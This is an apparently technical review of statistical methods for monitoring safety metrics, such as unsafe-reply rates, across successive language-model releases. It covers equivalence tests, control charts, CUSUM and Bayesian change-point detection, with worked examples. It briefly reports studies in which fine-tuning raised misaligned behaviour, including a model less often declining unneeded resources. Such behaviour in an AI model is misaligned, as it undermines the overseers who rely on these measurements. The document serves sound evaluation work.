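The minimum detectable shift on the two question sets was about 3 to 11 points. It was smallest for Qwen when the model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time and its replies varied little. For Llama, and for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning switched off, detecting a 5-point shift would have taken 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. On the 35 harmful requests, the minimum detectable shift was 11 to 23 points. This minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so 500 similar requests would reduce it to roughly 3 to 6 points.

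Kaplan also found that the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability of a comparison, and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision but a better judge would hardly help. Messing attributed over 40% of the variance on a safety benchmark to differences between judges, which doesn't contradict Kaplan because the two measured different things. Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice, which measures that judge's consistency, while Messing compared several judges, which measures how much the score depends on the choice of judge. Much of that dependence cancels when the same judge scores both versions.

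A preliminary run had too little data to measure a change precisely. With about 25 prompts per type of behaviour, the score for turning down unneeded resources fell by 18 points after harmful fine-tuning, with an interval of roughly 7 to 30. In the larger experiment, which used new questions, the score fell by 12 points. A smaller fall was likely the second time, because Kaplan chose this behaviour for further study after seeing the large fall in the first run.

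Rare failures require far more data. Fine-tuning studies often report misalignment rates below 1%, and Kaplan estimates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, in line with the formula above. Many such studies draw their replies from a handful of questions. One well-known evaluation has eight questions, and only these count as independent, no matter how many replies a model gives to each.

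### Why capability tests can detect smaller changes

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) makes a much finer comparison, testing whether a model loses accuracy when engineers compress it to run more cheaply. It applies a one-sided form of McNemar's test to six public benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, or 20,282 for the largest model. In four comparisons that should have made no difference, such as moving the same model to other hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the right-or-wrong verdicts changed, and the test flagged none of the four.

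The researchers report that the test can attribute an accuracy loss of 0.3% to real degradation. This figure comes from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that lost 0.29 points when it stored its working memory at lower precision. The p-value, the probability of a loss at least that large if the models were equally good, was 0.025. That is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers tested 13 compressed variants, each with three ways of combining the benchmarks, and one of the three gave a p-value of 0.076 for this model. The evidence is much stronger for a loss of 0.79 points in a smaller Llama model, where the p-value was 0.00002.

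Even taken at face value, the 0.3% depends on two conditions that a small safety battery lacks. The test used 20,282 questions, and it compared a model with a compressed version that was nearly the same, so the two disagreed on only 4.2% of questions. With the same rate of disagreement on 500 prompts, the minimum detectable shift would be about 2.6 points. Detecting a shift of 0.3 points with 80% power would take about 36,000 prompts, more than Kübler and colleagues had. On the developer's battery, 0.3 points is one or two replies. The benchmarks also have answer keys, whereas a safety score usually depends on a judge.

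Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose verdicts are unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times over a benchmark of 12,032 questions and removed the 5,604 whose verdict never changed. The remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, since a question that both models always get right adds nothing to the comparison. It would be risky on a safety battery, because most of the prompts whose verdict never changes are ones the old version always refuses, and the failure the developer most wants to catch is a new version starting to answer them.

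Another of their tests, which is easier to adopt, takes the benchmark with the most striking loss and simulates how striking the worst loss in the group would look by chance. A developer could do the same with categories of harm, since an overall rate can miss a shift confined to one category. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven types of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although the score for one type fell by 18 points. But each category has less data. If the 500 prompts were divided equally into ten categories, the unsafe rate in one of them would have to rise from 2% to about 18% for a test of that category alone to have 80% power.

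### Small differences that hide large ones

Successive versions of a model can differ on many more prompts than a compressed copy differs from its original. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 improved on about 11% of questions compared with Llama 3 and got worse on 10%. Cacioli also examined a larger update, from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, using the same 2,000 questions. Accuracy rose 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%, as the model improved on 15.3% of questions and got worse on 12.7%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved in the other three subjects.

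Cacioli counted a question as changed if its success rate over ten replies moved by more than 1.96 times a standard error. He used the same standard error for every question in a pair of models, which makes the rule too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. For the Llama pair, a change of two answers in ten was enough. An unchanged model that gets a question right half the time will show a difference at least that large in about half of all repeats, so the counts of changed questions are probably too high. The number of questions on which Qwen got worse was within the range Cacioli found by shuffling the version labels.

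Questions still changed in both directions after allowing for this. Among the questions counted as changed, the median change was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen, and chance seldom produces changes that large. For the Llama pair, using a single greedy reply to each question missed 42% of the questions counted as changed. Of the changes it showed, 25% were on questions counted as unchanged when using ten replies.

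These are knowledge questions with a correct answer, and Llama 3 got 37% of them right, so many answers could change in either direction. Such changes are more limited on safety batteries where models rarely fail. If two versions have unsafe rates of 2% and 4%, they can disagree on at most 6% of prompts. On a harder battery, where a model fails 40% of the time, the versions could disagree on a fifth of the prompts, and the developer would then need about 3,900 prompts to detect a shift of 2 points.

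### What "no shift found" allows one to say

A test that finds no shift may have had too little data. To claim that a new version is no worse, the developer has to show that any rise is smaller than a tolerated margin m. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the shift is at least m in one direction or the other, and the developer may claim equivalence only if the data reject it. This requires the 90% confidence interval for the shift to lie entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.

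Suppose the old and new versions each give 10 unsafe replies to the same 500 prompts, and 14 prompts changed outcome, seven in each direction. The measured shift is zero, with a 90% interval from −1.2 to +1.2 points, so the developer can rule out a rise of more than 1.2 points. If the tolerance is a rise of one point, the developer can't tell whether the new version exceeds it.

Kaplan reports every null result as a bound of this kind, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Placing 100 harmful medical answers in the conversation moved Qwen's score on the resources questions by 0.9 points, with a bound of 2.5. Llama's score fell by 2.2 points after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, with a bound of 8.6. Neither change was significant, but the data exclude a shift of 5 points only for Qwen.

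Such inconclusive results are common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 1,207 of them, the data were insufficient to show either a difference or equivalence within 2 points. The two models had the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, none of which had stated a margin in advance.

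To plan an equivalence test on paired prompts, Singh uses the formula

n = 6.18 D / m²

where 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.842. This assumes that the true shift is zero. With disagreement on 3% of prompts and a margin of one point, the developer would need about 1,850 prompts. Singh describes the formula as giving 80% power, but that holds only when the aim is to rule out a rise. To rule out a change in either direction, the measured difference has to clear both limits, which happens 60% of the time at that sample size. A safety team normally cares only about a rise, so the formula suits it. If the new version is in fact half a point worse, still within the tolerance, the requirement quadruples, because only half the margin is left.

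Researchers should choose the equivalence margin before they take measurements. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies the effects of updating the judge model, takes bounds computed afterwards to show which effects the data exclude, not to prove equivalence. It treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is wider than any defensible margin. Kaplan's reference value of 5 points was also not fixed before the measurements.

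## Control charts and CUSUM across a series of versions

A test of two versions starts afresh with each release and ignores the rest of the series. Control charts are rules for watching a series that keeps growing. The developer plots each new score, or a running total of the scores, and investigates whenever the plotted value crosses a preset limit. (Numbers about the developer with 500 prompts are again illustrative.)

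### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs proposed the first control chart in 1924 to help telephone engineers separate the ordinary variation of a production process from variation with a specific cause. To build one, the developer estimates the metric's usual level from a baseline and draws it as a centre line, then works out the standard deviation of the plotted points when nothing has changed and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the centre. Any point outside the limits counts as an alarm.

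For a proportion measured on n independent replies, with a baseline rate of p̄, the limits are

p̄ ± 3 √[p̄(1 − p̄) / n]

With a baseline of 2% and 500 replies, the standard deviation is 0.63 percentage points and the upper limit is 3.88%, or 19.4 unsafe replies. An alarm therefore requires at least 20 unsafe replies, and the fourth version gave 20. The lower limit is 0.12%, so a version with no unsafe replies would also cause an alarm. That alarm would be worth investigating, because a broken judge would give the same result.

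The average run length is the expected number of points until a chart signals. A chart has one average run length for the case of no shift, which should be long, and another for each size of shift, which should be short. If the points are independent and each has probability q of falling outside the limits, the average run length is 1/q. Normally distributed points fall outside three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, which gives a false alarm about every 370 points, or every 741 if only the upper limit counts. Counts of rare failures have a longer upper tail than the normal curve, so the developer's upper limit actually gives a false alarm about every 320 versions. (The skew gets worse as failures get rarer, and there are separate charts for rare events.)

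False alarms arrive at irregular intervals that average 370 points. Half of them come within the first 256 points and a tenth within the first 39.

The chart works well for large shifts. After a rise from 2% to 4%, each version has a 53% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm comes after 1.9 versions on average. After a rise to 3%, the chance is only 12% per version and the average wait is about eight versions. The chart is slow to detect the smaller shift because it compares each version with the limit separately. Seven versions in a row measured at 3% would be good evidence of a shift, but none of them would cross the limit.

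Engineers have long added rules to catch such patterns. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) lists the best-known set, the Western Electric rules. These also signal when two out of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the centre line, or when eight in a row fall on the same side of it. Each extra rule adds false alarms, and the eight-point rule is of little use to a developer whose model family may end after ten versions.

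### The exponentially weighted moving average

Another way to use the earlier points is to plot a weighted average that gives the newest point the most weight:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the metric for version t, zₜ is the plotted value and z₀ is the baseline. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and textbooks recommend values from about 0.05 to 0.3. With λ = 0.2, the newest version counts for 20% of the average, the previous one for 16%, the one before that for 12.8%, and so on.

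Averaging reduces noise, so the limits can be tighter. If a single point has standard deviation σ, the limits at version t are

baseline ± 3σ √{ [λ / (2 − λ)] [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] }

The last bracket matters only at the start of a series, when the average still depends heavily on its starting value. With λ = 0.2, the limits settle at one σ from the baseline. In the running example, this puts the upper limit at 2.63%, compared with 3.88% on the Shewhart chart.

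The moving average detects small and gradual shifts better than the Shewhart chart. It is slower to detect large ones because a single bad version moves the average only a fifth of the way to the new rate. Suppose the unsafe rate starts at 2.0% in the first version and climbs by 0.4 percentage points per version. Ignoring sampling noise, the moving average crosses its limit at the fifth version, when the rate is 3.6%, and the Shewhart chart crosses its limit at the sixth.

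### CUSUM

The third chart keeps a running total of the evidence for a shift. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and its name is short for cumulative sum. The developer has to specify two distributions, f₀ for the baseline and f₁ for a shift worth detecting, which here are unsafe rates of 2% and 4%. Each reply then receives a score called the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of its probability under f₁ divided by its probability under f₀. The chart adds the scores and never lets the total fall below zero:

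Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ)]), starting from S₀ = 0

The alarm comes when Sₜ reaches a threshold b.

An unsafe reply is twice as likely at an unsafe rate of 4% as at 2%, so it adds log(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the total. A safe reply is slightly less likely at 4%, so it subtracts |log(0.96/0.98)| = 0.0206. One unsafe reply cancels about 34 safe ones. The total therefore keeps falling back to zero when the unsafe rate is 2%, with 49 safe replies for each unsafe one, and climbs when the rate is 4%, with only 24.

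Stopping the total at zero prevents good results from earlier versions from hiding a later problem. Without that floor, three safe versions would push the total far below zero, and the fourth version's failures would have to offset that deficit before the total could rise above zero.

The developer can also update the sum once per version. A version with X unsafe replies out of 500 then adds 0.714X − 10.3 to the sum, which is positive when X is 15 or more. The table shows both kinds of chart for the four versions of the running example and for two more versions, with 19 and 21 unsafe replies.

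| Version | Unsafe replies | Moving average (upper limit) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.00% (2.38%) | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.04% (2.48%) | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.99% (2.54%) | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.39% (2.57%) | 3.97 |
| 5 | 19 | 2.67% (2.59%) | 7.22 |
| 6 | 21 | 2.98% (2.60%) | 11.90 |

*Illustration: λ = 0.2, CUSUM updated once per version.*

The Shewhart chart signals at the fourth version and the moving average at the fifth. The timing of CUSUM's alarm depends on its threshold. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show the trade-off between speed and false alarms on simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 more observations. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but produced a false alarm at observation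 112.

The choice of f₁ also affects how fast the sum climbs. If the sum is designed for a rise to 4% but the true rate rises only to 3%, it climbs at a tenth of the speed it would at 4%. A developer who cares about a rise to 3% should compute the scores for 3%.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page described his chart by two average run lengths, one with no change and one with the change present from the first observation. As *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains, the second is an incomplete measure of detection delay because a change can come at any time. No rule achieves the ideal of the shortest expected delay for every change time among all rules with the same average run length when there is no change.

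Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, got around this by judging each rule on its worst case. For every possible time of change, he took the expected delay after the least favourable history, and then the longest of these delays. For CUSUM, the least favourable history is one that leaves the sum at zero just before the change. Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay gets as close as possible to the best achievable, in relative terms, as the required run length without a shift grows towards infinity. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard, at any required run length. (Strictly, Xie and colleagues note, the exact result is for a slight variant that lets the sum dip below zero for one step.)

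Both proofs assume that the observations are independent, that all follow f₀ before the change and f₁ after it, and that the analyst knows both distributions. A developer has to estimate f₀ and guess f₁. The replies are also not quite independent, since every version gets the same 500 prompts and some resemble each other. If related prompts are adjacent in the battery, their failures cluster, and the sum crosses the threshold more often than the theory predicts. For dependent data, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes later rules that are optimal in Lorden's limiting sense, provided the analyst can model the dependence.

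Which chart is best also depends on the goal. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false-alarm rate, a Shewhart chart of the log-likelihood ratio maximises the probability of detecting a change at the observation where it occurs. A developer deciding whether to release the version being tested may care more about that probability than about the average detection delay. CUSUM is better suited to shifts too small to detect from a single observation.

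### From run length to delay

Lorden's theory also gives an estimate of the delay:

delay ≈ log(average run length without a shift) / D(f₁‖f₀)

D(f₁‖f₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation drawn from f₁. It measures how much evidence for the shift each observation provides, on average, after the shift has happened. In the running example it is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.0079 per reply. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 replies, the logarithm is 11.5 and the delay is about 1,450 replies, or three versions.

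The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 290 replies to it. A smaller shift takes much longer to detect. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the divergence is 0.0022, which makes the delay 3.6 times as long.

The formula holds in the limit of very long run lengths, and in this example it is much too pessimistic. Setting the threshold at 11.5, the logarithm of 100,000, guarantees an average of at least 100,000 replies between false alarms, but the true average is about 20 million. A calculation that includes the terms dropped in the limit gives a threshold of about 6.2 for an average of 100,000. The delay is then about 690 replies, or less than one and a half versions. In the table above, this lower threshold would raise the alarm at the fifth version instead of the sixth. Developers can find such thresholds by simulation,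 which is easy once they have specified f₀.

CUSUM and the Shewhart chart can be compared fairly if both have the same average interval between false alarms, here 320 versions, or 160,000 replies. CUSUM then detects a rise to 4% after about 750 replies, and the Shewhart chart after about 940. For a rise to 3%, a CUSUM designed for that shift takes about 2,150 replies and the Shewhart chart about 4,100.

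### When ordinary releases differ

These calculations pool the replies from the first three versions and assume a single unsafe rate until the shift. Actual releases routinely differ from each other. Between-release variation is the part of these differences that would remain however many prompts the developer used.

Suppose the true rates of ordinary releases scatter around 2% with standard deviation τ, each release independently of the others. The variance of a plotted point is then

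p̄(1 − p̄) / n + τ²

With 500 prompts, a τ of one percentage point raises the standard deviation of each plotted rate from 0.63 to 1.18 percentage points and the upper limit from 3.9% to 5.5%. If the average rate then shifts to 4%, each new version has only a 12% chance of crossing the limit.

| Prompts | Sampling noise only | τ = 0.5 points | τ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
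| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

*Illustration: average number of versions until an alarm after a rise from 2% to 4%, using only the upper three-sigma limit and a normal approximation.*

When sampling noise is the only source of variation, the alarm takes about two versions, and using more prompts reduces that to one. When releases also vary with a standard deviation of one point, the alarm takes about eight versions, and an unlimited number of prompts would reduce that only to about six. For a developer with six releases a year, a six-version delay means an unsafe model is in use for about a year before the alarm.

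Accumulating evidence across versions speeds up detection more than adding prompts does. A CUSUM on the version scores, designed for the same shift and false-alarm rate, takes about four versions to detect the shift with 500 prompts and about three with unlimited prompts. These delays are still long, but they are half those of the Shewhart chart.

Leaving τ out of the limits would cause false alarms on ordinary releases. With τ at one percentage point and a limit of 3.88%, about one ordinary version in 18 would trigger a false alarm. Using 5,000 prompts would tighten the limit to 2.6% and raise the false alarm rate to more than one in four. A larger test set can therefore make the chart less reliable if the limits ignore variation between releases.

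At τ = 1 point, a version with a 5% unsafe rate would cause no alarm, so the team still needs the fixed tolerance Δ alongside the chart.

Assuming independent scatter makes the chart look more reliable than it may be. Developers often build a version from its predecessor, so a higher rate in one release may carry over to the next. If each release starts from the last one's rate and adds a random change of one percentage point, the rate will typically be two points from where it started after four releases. A rise from 2% to 4% is then unremarkable, and the chart has no stable centre line. For correlated data, Chang and Ghafariasl describe charts of forecast errors, where the analyst predicts each point from the earlier ones and plots the difference. Fitting the forecast takes a longer series than most model families provide.

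### Charts for proportions that vary too much

Quality engineers ran into the same problem with defect rates in large batches. With enough items per batch, the binomial limits become so narrow that nearly every batch falls outside them. A common solution is David Laney's p-prime chart, which widens the limits by an amount estimated from the series itself.

The analyst first converts each proportion pᵢ, based on nᵢ replies, into a score that would have a standard deviation of 1 if sampling were the only noise:

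zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄) / √[p̄(1 − p̄) / nᵢ]

The next step is to average the absolute differences between neighbouring scores and divide by 1.128, the average gap between two independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The result, σ_z, estimates how many times larger the actual variation is than sampling noise. The limits are

p̄ ± 3σ_z √[p̄(1 − p̄) / nᵢ]

If σ_z is 1, this is the ordinary chart. The estimate uses differences between neighbouring scores. One lasting shift appears in only one of these differences, so it doesn't inflate the estimate much in a long series.

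Mitra's rates for the four Gemma generations (5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%) show how this works with very few points. The ordinary chart puts the upper limit at about 10.3%, so Gemma 3 would cause an alarm. Adjusting for σ_z, estimated at about 3, raises the limit to about 18% and removes the alarm. But Gemma 3 is part of two of the three differences between consecutive generations used to estimate σ_z, so its own high rate helps widen the limits it is tested against.

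The first three versions of the running example have the opposite problem. The metric moved by only 0.2 and 0.4 points between them, which gives a σ_z of 0.42 and an upper limit of 2.8%. If the replies are independent, about 13% of unchanged versions would exceed that limit. A σ_z below 1 can be genuine if the versions keep failing the same prompts, but it can also be luck. Two differences are too few to tell which, so a cautious developer would treat 1 as the minimum.

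### Baselines from a few versions

Chang and Ghafariasl give a standard guideline of 100 to 125 observations for setting up a control chart. A developer with three earlier versions has to estimate the usual rate and variation from far fewer.

An error in the estimated baseline rate changes the number of false alarms considerably. In the running example, the baseline of 30 unsafe replies out of 1,500 gives a rate of 2%, with a standard error of 0.36 percentage points. If the true rate was 2.4%, a limit of 20 unsafe replies gives a false alarm about once in 50 versions, instead of the once in 320 expected at 2%. If it was 1.6%, false alarms come about once in 4,500 versions, but the chart takes longer to detect a rise.

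Variation is even harder to estimate. If the data are normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from three versions falls between 23% and 173% of the true value 90% of the time. With ten versions the range is 61% to 137%, and with 100 versions it is 88% to 112%.

To keep false alarms at one in 741 while allowing for this uncertainty, the developer has to set the limits more than three standard deviations from the mean. The multiple is 4.3 with ten earlier versions and 22 with three. The first three scores in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the upper limit would be about 6.4%, and the fourth version's 4.0% would not raise an alarm. With only three earlier versions and no assumption about the size of ordinary variation, the developer can detect only very large shifts.

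Chang and Ghafariasl describe several ways to start with little data. Hawkins proposed a self-starting CUSUM in 1987, which replaces the unknown mean and standard deviation with running estimates that improve as data arrive. The developer doesn't have to wait to start monitoring, but an early shift becomes part of the estimates, and the worse rate may then count as normal. The moving baselines that Helm and colleagues tested have a similar problem.

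Factories that make a few items of one product and then switch to another use short-run charts. The factories subtract each product's target value from its measurements and plot all products together, assuming each product varies by the same amount. If the variation differs, they also divide by the standard deviation of the product's group. A developer could likewise pool the changes between releases across a small, a medium and a large model line, which would give three times as many differences for estimating τ. That works only if the lines vary by similar amounts. Lines that share training data may also shift together, in which case three differences provide little more information than one.

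The last option is to borrow the limits for a new product from similar earlier products. A developer could, for example, take τ from the previous model family. That value is probably better than an estimate from three points, but a change in training method could make it wrong.

### Ten versions are not 370

Charts with average run lengths in the hundreds suit a machine that produces hundreds of measurements in a few weeks. At six releases a year, a run of 370 versions would take more than 60 years. For a model family that ends after ten versions, the useful quantities are the probability of any false alarm in those ten and the probability of catching a shift before the family ends.

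Suppose ordinary releases vary by one point, as before, and the average rate rises from 2% to 4% at the sixth of ten versions. With an upper three-sigma limit of 5.5%, the chance of any false alarm over ten unchanged versions is 1.3%, and the chance of catching the shift in the last five versions is 48%. Accepting a 10% chance of a false alarm lowers the limit to 4.7% and raises the chance of catching the shift to 82%. Most safety teams would presumably prefer the lower limit, although a team that tracks many metrics would see false alarms more often than in this calculation, which covers only one.

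### Use on language models

Almost nobody seems to have published a control chart of safety metrics across model versions. In her 2026 article, Xie recommends change-point monitoring for refusals and unsafe replies after model updates, and suggests that an alarm could lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. She gives no data, and Helm and colleagues tested their charts only in simulation, so there is no evidence on how often such a chart would raise a false alarm in practice or how many harmful shifts it would catch.

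The closest test on real model output measures accuracy within a conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track something that changed at every turn, such as a budget or the stock of several warehouses. A program computed the correct answer at each turn. For each model, the questions became harder at set points in 18 of the 30 conversations and stayed equally difficult in the other 12. The increases in difficulty stand in for real shifts, and the 12 steady conversations serve as null tests.

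In the main test of the charts, each question came with a correct summary of the current state, so that the model's earlier mistakes could not accumulate. Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on the average accuracy over 20 turns detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. Another rule tracked contradictions between consecutive steps of the model's reasoning, which requires no answer key. It signalled in 11 of the 18 conversations with a change for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but also in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 without one.

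The monitor failed partly because it averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not signal before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. In a later analysis, Şenol compared single turns with a baseline from turns 1 to 30, again using thresholds from GPT-4o-mini. This CUSUM caught 14 of 18 changes in Llama, but it also signalled in 3 of the 12 steady conversations. Another detector never signalled because of a mistake in its code. Developers can find such design and coding faults by testing a chart on artificial data with a known shift before relying on it.

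The conversations were also too short to reliably detect shifts of this size. In simulations with a target of 5% false alarms, a single conversation gave an 80% chance of detection only if accuracy fell by about 50 points, but the actual falls were 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduced the detectable fall to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. Testing more prompts per version similarly helps a developer detect smaller falls, but only until variation between releases becomes the main source of noise.

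In a separate part of the experiment, the models received the full conversation instead of the summary, and the charts had no usable baseline. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, and the decline began before the charts had collected a reference period. Accuracy also fell in the steady conversations that should have defined normal behaviour, where the questions never got harder. For most of the CUSUM and other rules applied to accuracy, no threshold kept false alarms to the 5% target. A developer who starts a chart in the middle of a decline would have the same problem, because the baseline would already include part of the shift.

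Şenol also shows that a few series without alarms are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If n unchanged series produce no alarm, the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a false alarm is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 78% for two series and 22% for twelve. By the same formula, a developer whose chart has raised no alarm across ten unchanged versions can conclude only that the chart's false-alarm rate is probably below 26% per version.

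## Bayesian online change-point detection

A control chart either signals or stays silent. The Bayesian approach gives a probability for every possible date of the last change, and the developer updates those probabilities with each new version. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, set out the best-known form of the calculation and tried it on measurements from a borehole, stock returns and the dates of coal mining disasters. (Numbers about the developer with 500 prompts are again illustrative.)

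### Run length, hazard and recursion

The method models the series as a sequence of segments, each with a constant risk parameter. Each new segment gets a new value from a prior distribution, which describes the rates the developer thought plausible before seeing any data. The run length rₜ is the number of earlier versions in the same segment as version t, so it is 0 if version t starts a new segment.

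The hazard is the probability, before anyone sees the new score, that the next version starts a new segment. Adams and MacKay let it depend on how long the current segment has lasted:

H(τ) = P(a segment lasts exactly τ versions) / P(a segment lasts at least τ versions)

The simplest choice is a constant. A hazard of 1/10 means that segments last ten versions on average.

For counts of unsafe replies, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b). The developer might choose Beta(1, 49). Its mean is 2%, it puts 95% of the probability below a rate of 5.9%, and it carries about as much information as 50 earlier replies of which one was unsafe. The probability of x unsafe replies out of n is then the beta-binomial

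P(x | a, b) = C(n, x) · B(a + x, b + n − x) / B(a, b)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x replies out of n, and B(a, b) is (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)! for whole numbers.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give version 1 a run length of 0 with probability 1.
2. When the count for version t arrives, list the run lengths it could have. For each one, start from the prior and add the counts of the earlier versions in that segment. A version with x unsafe replies out of n turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + x, b + n − x).
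3. Compute the beta-binomial probability of the new count under each of these distributions. This is the predictive probability.
4. Weight the results by the hazard:
   - no change: P(rₜ = r + 1) ∝ (1 − H) · P(xₜ | the previous r + 1 counts) · P(rₜ₋₁ = r)
   - change: P(rₜ = 0) ∝ H · P(xₜ | prior)
5. Divide every result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and return to step 2.

This follows the form in *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (Gundersen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), where the newest observation can belong to the new segment. In Adams and MacKay's algorithm, a run length of 0 means that a new segment starts after the newest observation. With a constant hazard, the probability of a zero run length always equals the hazard, whatever the data, so a developer using that algorithm can't detect a change by watching for a rise in P(rₜ = 0).

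### Four versions by hand

The four versions gave 10, 11, 9 and 20 unsafe replies. The first count turns the prior into Beta(11, 539). The second version's 11 unsafe replies have a probability of 0.083 under that distribution and 0.032 under the prior. With a hazard of 1/10, the weights are 0.9 × 0.083 = 0.0746 for no change and 0.1 × 0.032 = 0.0032 for a change, so the first two versions share a segment with probability 96%.

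The same steps give a 92% probability that the third version belongs with both earlier versions, 4% that it belongs with only the second, and 4% that it belongs with neither.

For the fourth version, the probability of 20 unsafe replies is 0.0138 in a new segment and 0.0043 if all four versions share one. The two remaining possibilities lie in between, and the weighted average for no change is 0.00435. The probability of a change at the fourth version is therefore

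0.1 × 0.0138 / (0.1 × 0.0138 + 0.9 × 0.00435) = 26%

With a hazard of 1/2, the same counts give 74%.

| Versions in the current segment | Probability of 20 unsafe replies | Posterior, hazard 1/10 | Posterior, hazard 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 only | 0.0138 | 26% | 74% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.0054 | 4% | 8% |
| 2 to 4 | 0.0055 | 3% | 5% |
| 1 to 4 | 0.0043 | 67% | 12% |

*Illustration: 500 prompts per version, Beta(1, 49) prior. Columns may not add to 100% because of rounding.*

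The data favour a change by a factor of only about three, so the conclusion depends largely on the prior odds. The two hypotheses are equally probable at a hazard of about 1/4. The evidence looks stronger on the Shewhart chart, where 20 unsafe replies crossed the three-sigma limit, because that limit is calculated as if the old rate were known to be exactly 2% and depends only on how rare 20 would be at that rate. In the Bayesian calculation the old rate is uncertain, and the new-segment hypothesis also gave 20 a fairly low probability because it spread its probability over many possible counts.

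More prompts would make the change clear. With 2,000 prompts per version and the same rates, the counts would be 40, 44, 36 and 80. The last count would be thousands of times more probable in a new segment than in the existing one, and the probability of a change would be 99.8% with a hazard of 1/10 and 99.96% with a hazard of 1/2.

More versions also help, though slowly. Suppose the next two versions give 19 and 21 unsafe replies out of 500, as before. With a hazard of 1/10, the probability that the current segment began at the fourth version rises from 26% to 46% and then to 68%.

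### What the developer gets besides an alarm

A probability of 26% gives the developer information that a point just below or just above a control limit does not, and the developer can use it directly in deciding what to do next.

The method also estimates the current unsafe rate. For each possible run length, the developer estimates the rate from the versions in that segment, then averages these estimates, weighting each by the probability of its run length. After the fourth version, the result is 2.9% with a hazard of 1/10 and 3.5% with a hazard of 1/2, compared with 2.5% for the plain average of all four versions and 4.0% for the fourth version alone. By the sixth version, with a hazard of 1/10, the estimate is 3.7%, compared with a plain average of 3.0%, because the first three versions now have little weight.

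Gundersen and colleagues describe the method as a kind of exponentially weighted moving average that learns its weights from the data. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) illustrates the advantage with an invented share price that averages $10 and then jumps to $20. A moving average with a fixed weight of 0.2 on each new price undervalues the share for several days after the jump, and a larger fixed weight makes the estimates noisier when the average is stable. The Bayesian model uses a small weight when the average is stable and a large one just after a change.

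The developer can use the release notes to set the hazard, and might choose 1/10 for a small patch and 1/2 for a new base model. The 26% and the 74% are then both reasonable, but for different releases. The developer has to set the hazard before seeing the score, because rereading the notes after a bad score and then deciding that the release was major counts that score twice.

### Choosing the hazard and the prior

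Without release notes, we can't tell from the counts in the running example whether a hazard of 1/10 or 1/2 is right. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010) note in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* that predictions can depend strongly on this choice. Their hierarchical solution puts a prior on the hazard and updates it with the data. This works best on long series. Suppose a model family has ten versions, and we know for certain that exactly one of the nine transitions was a change. Starting from a uniform prior, a 90% interval for the hazard still runs from 4% to 39%. Pooling several model families would narrow the interval if their hazards are similar.

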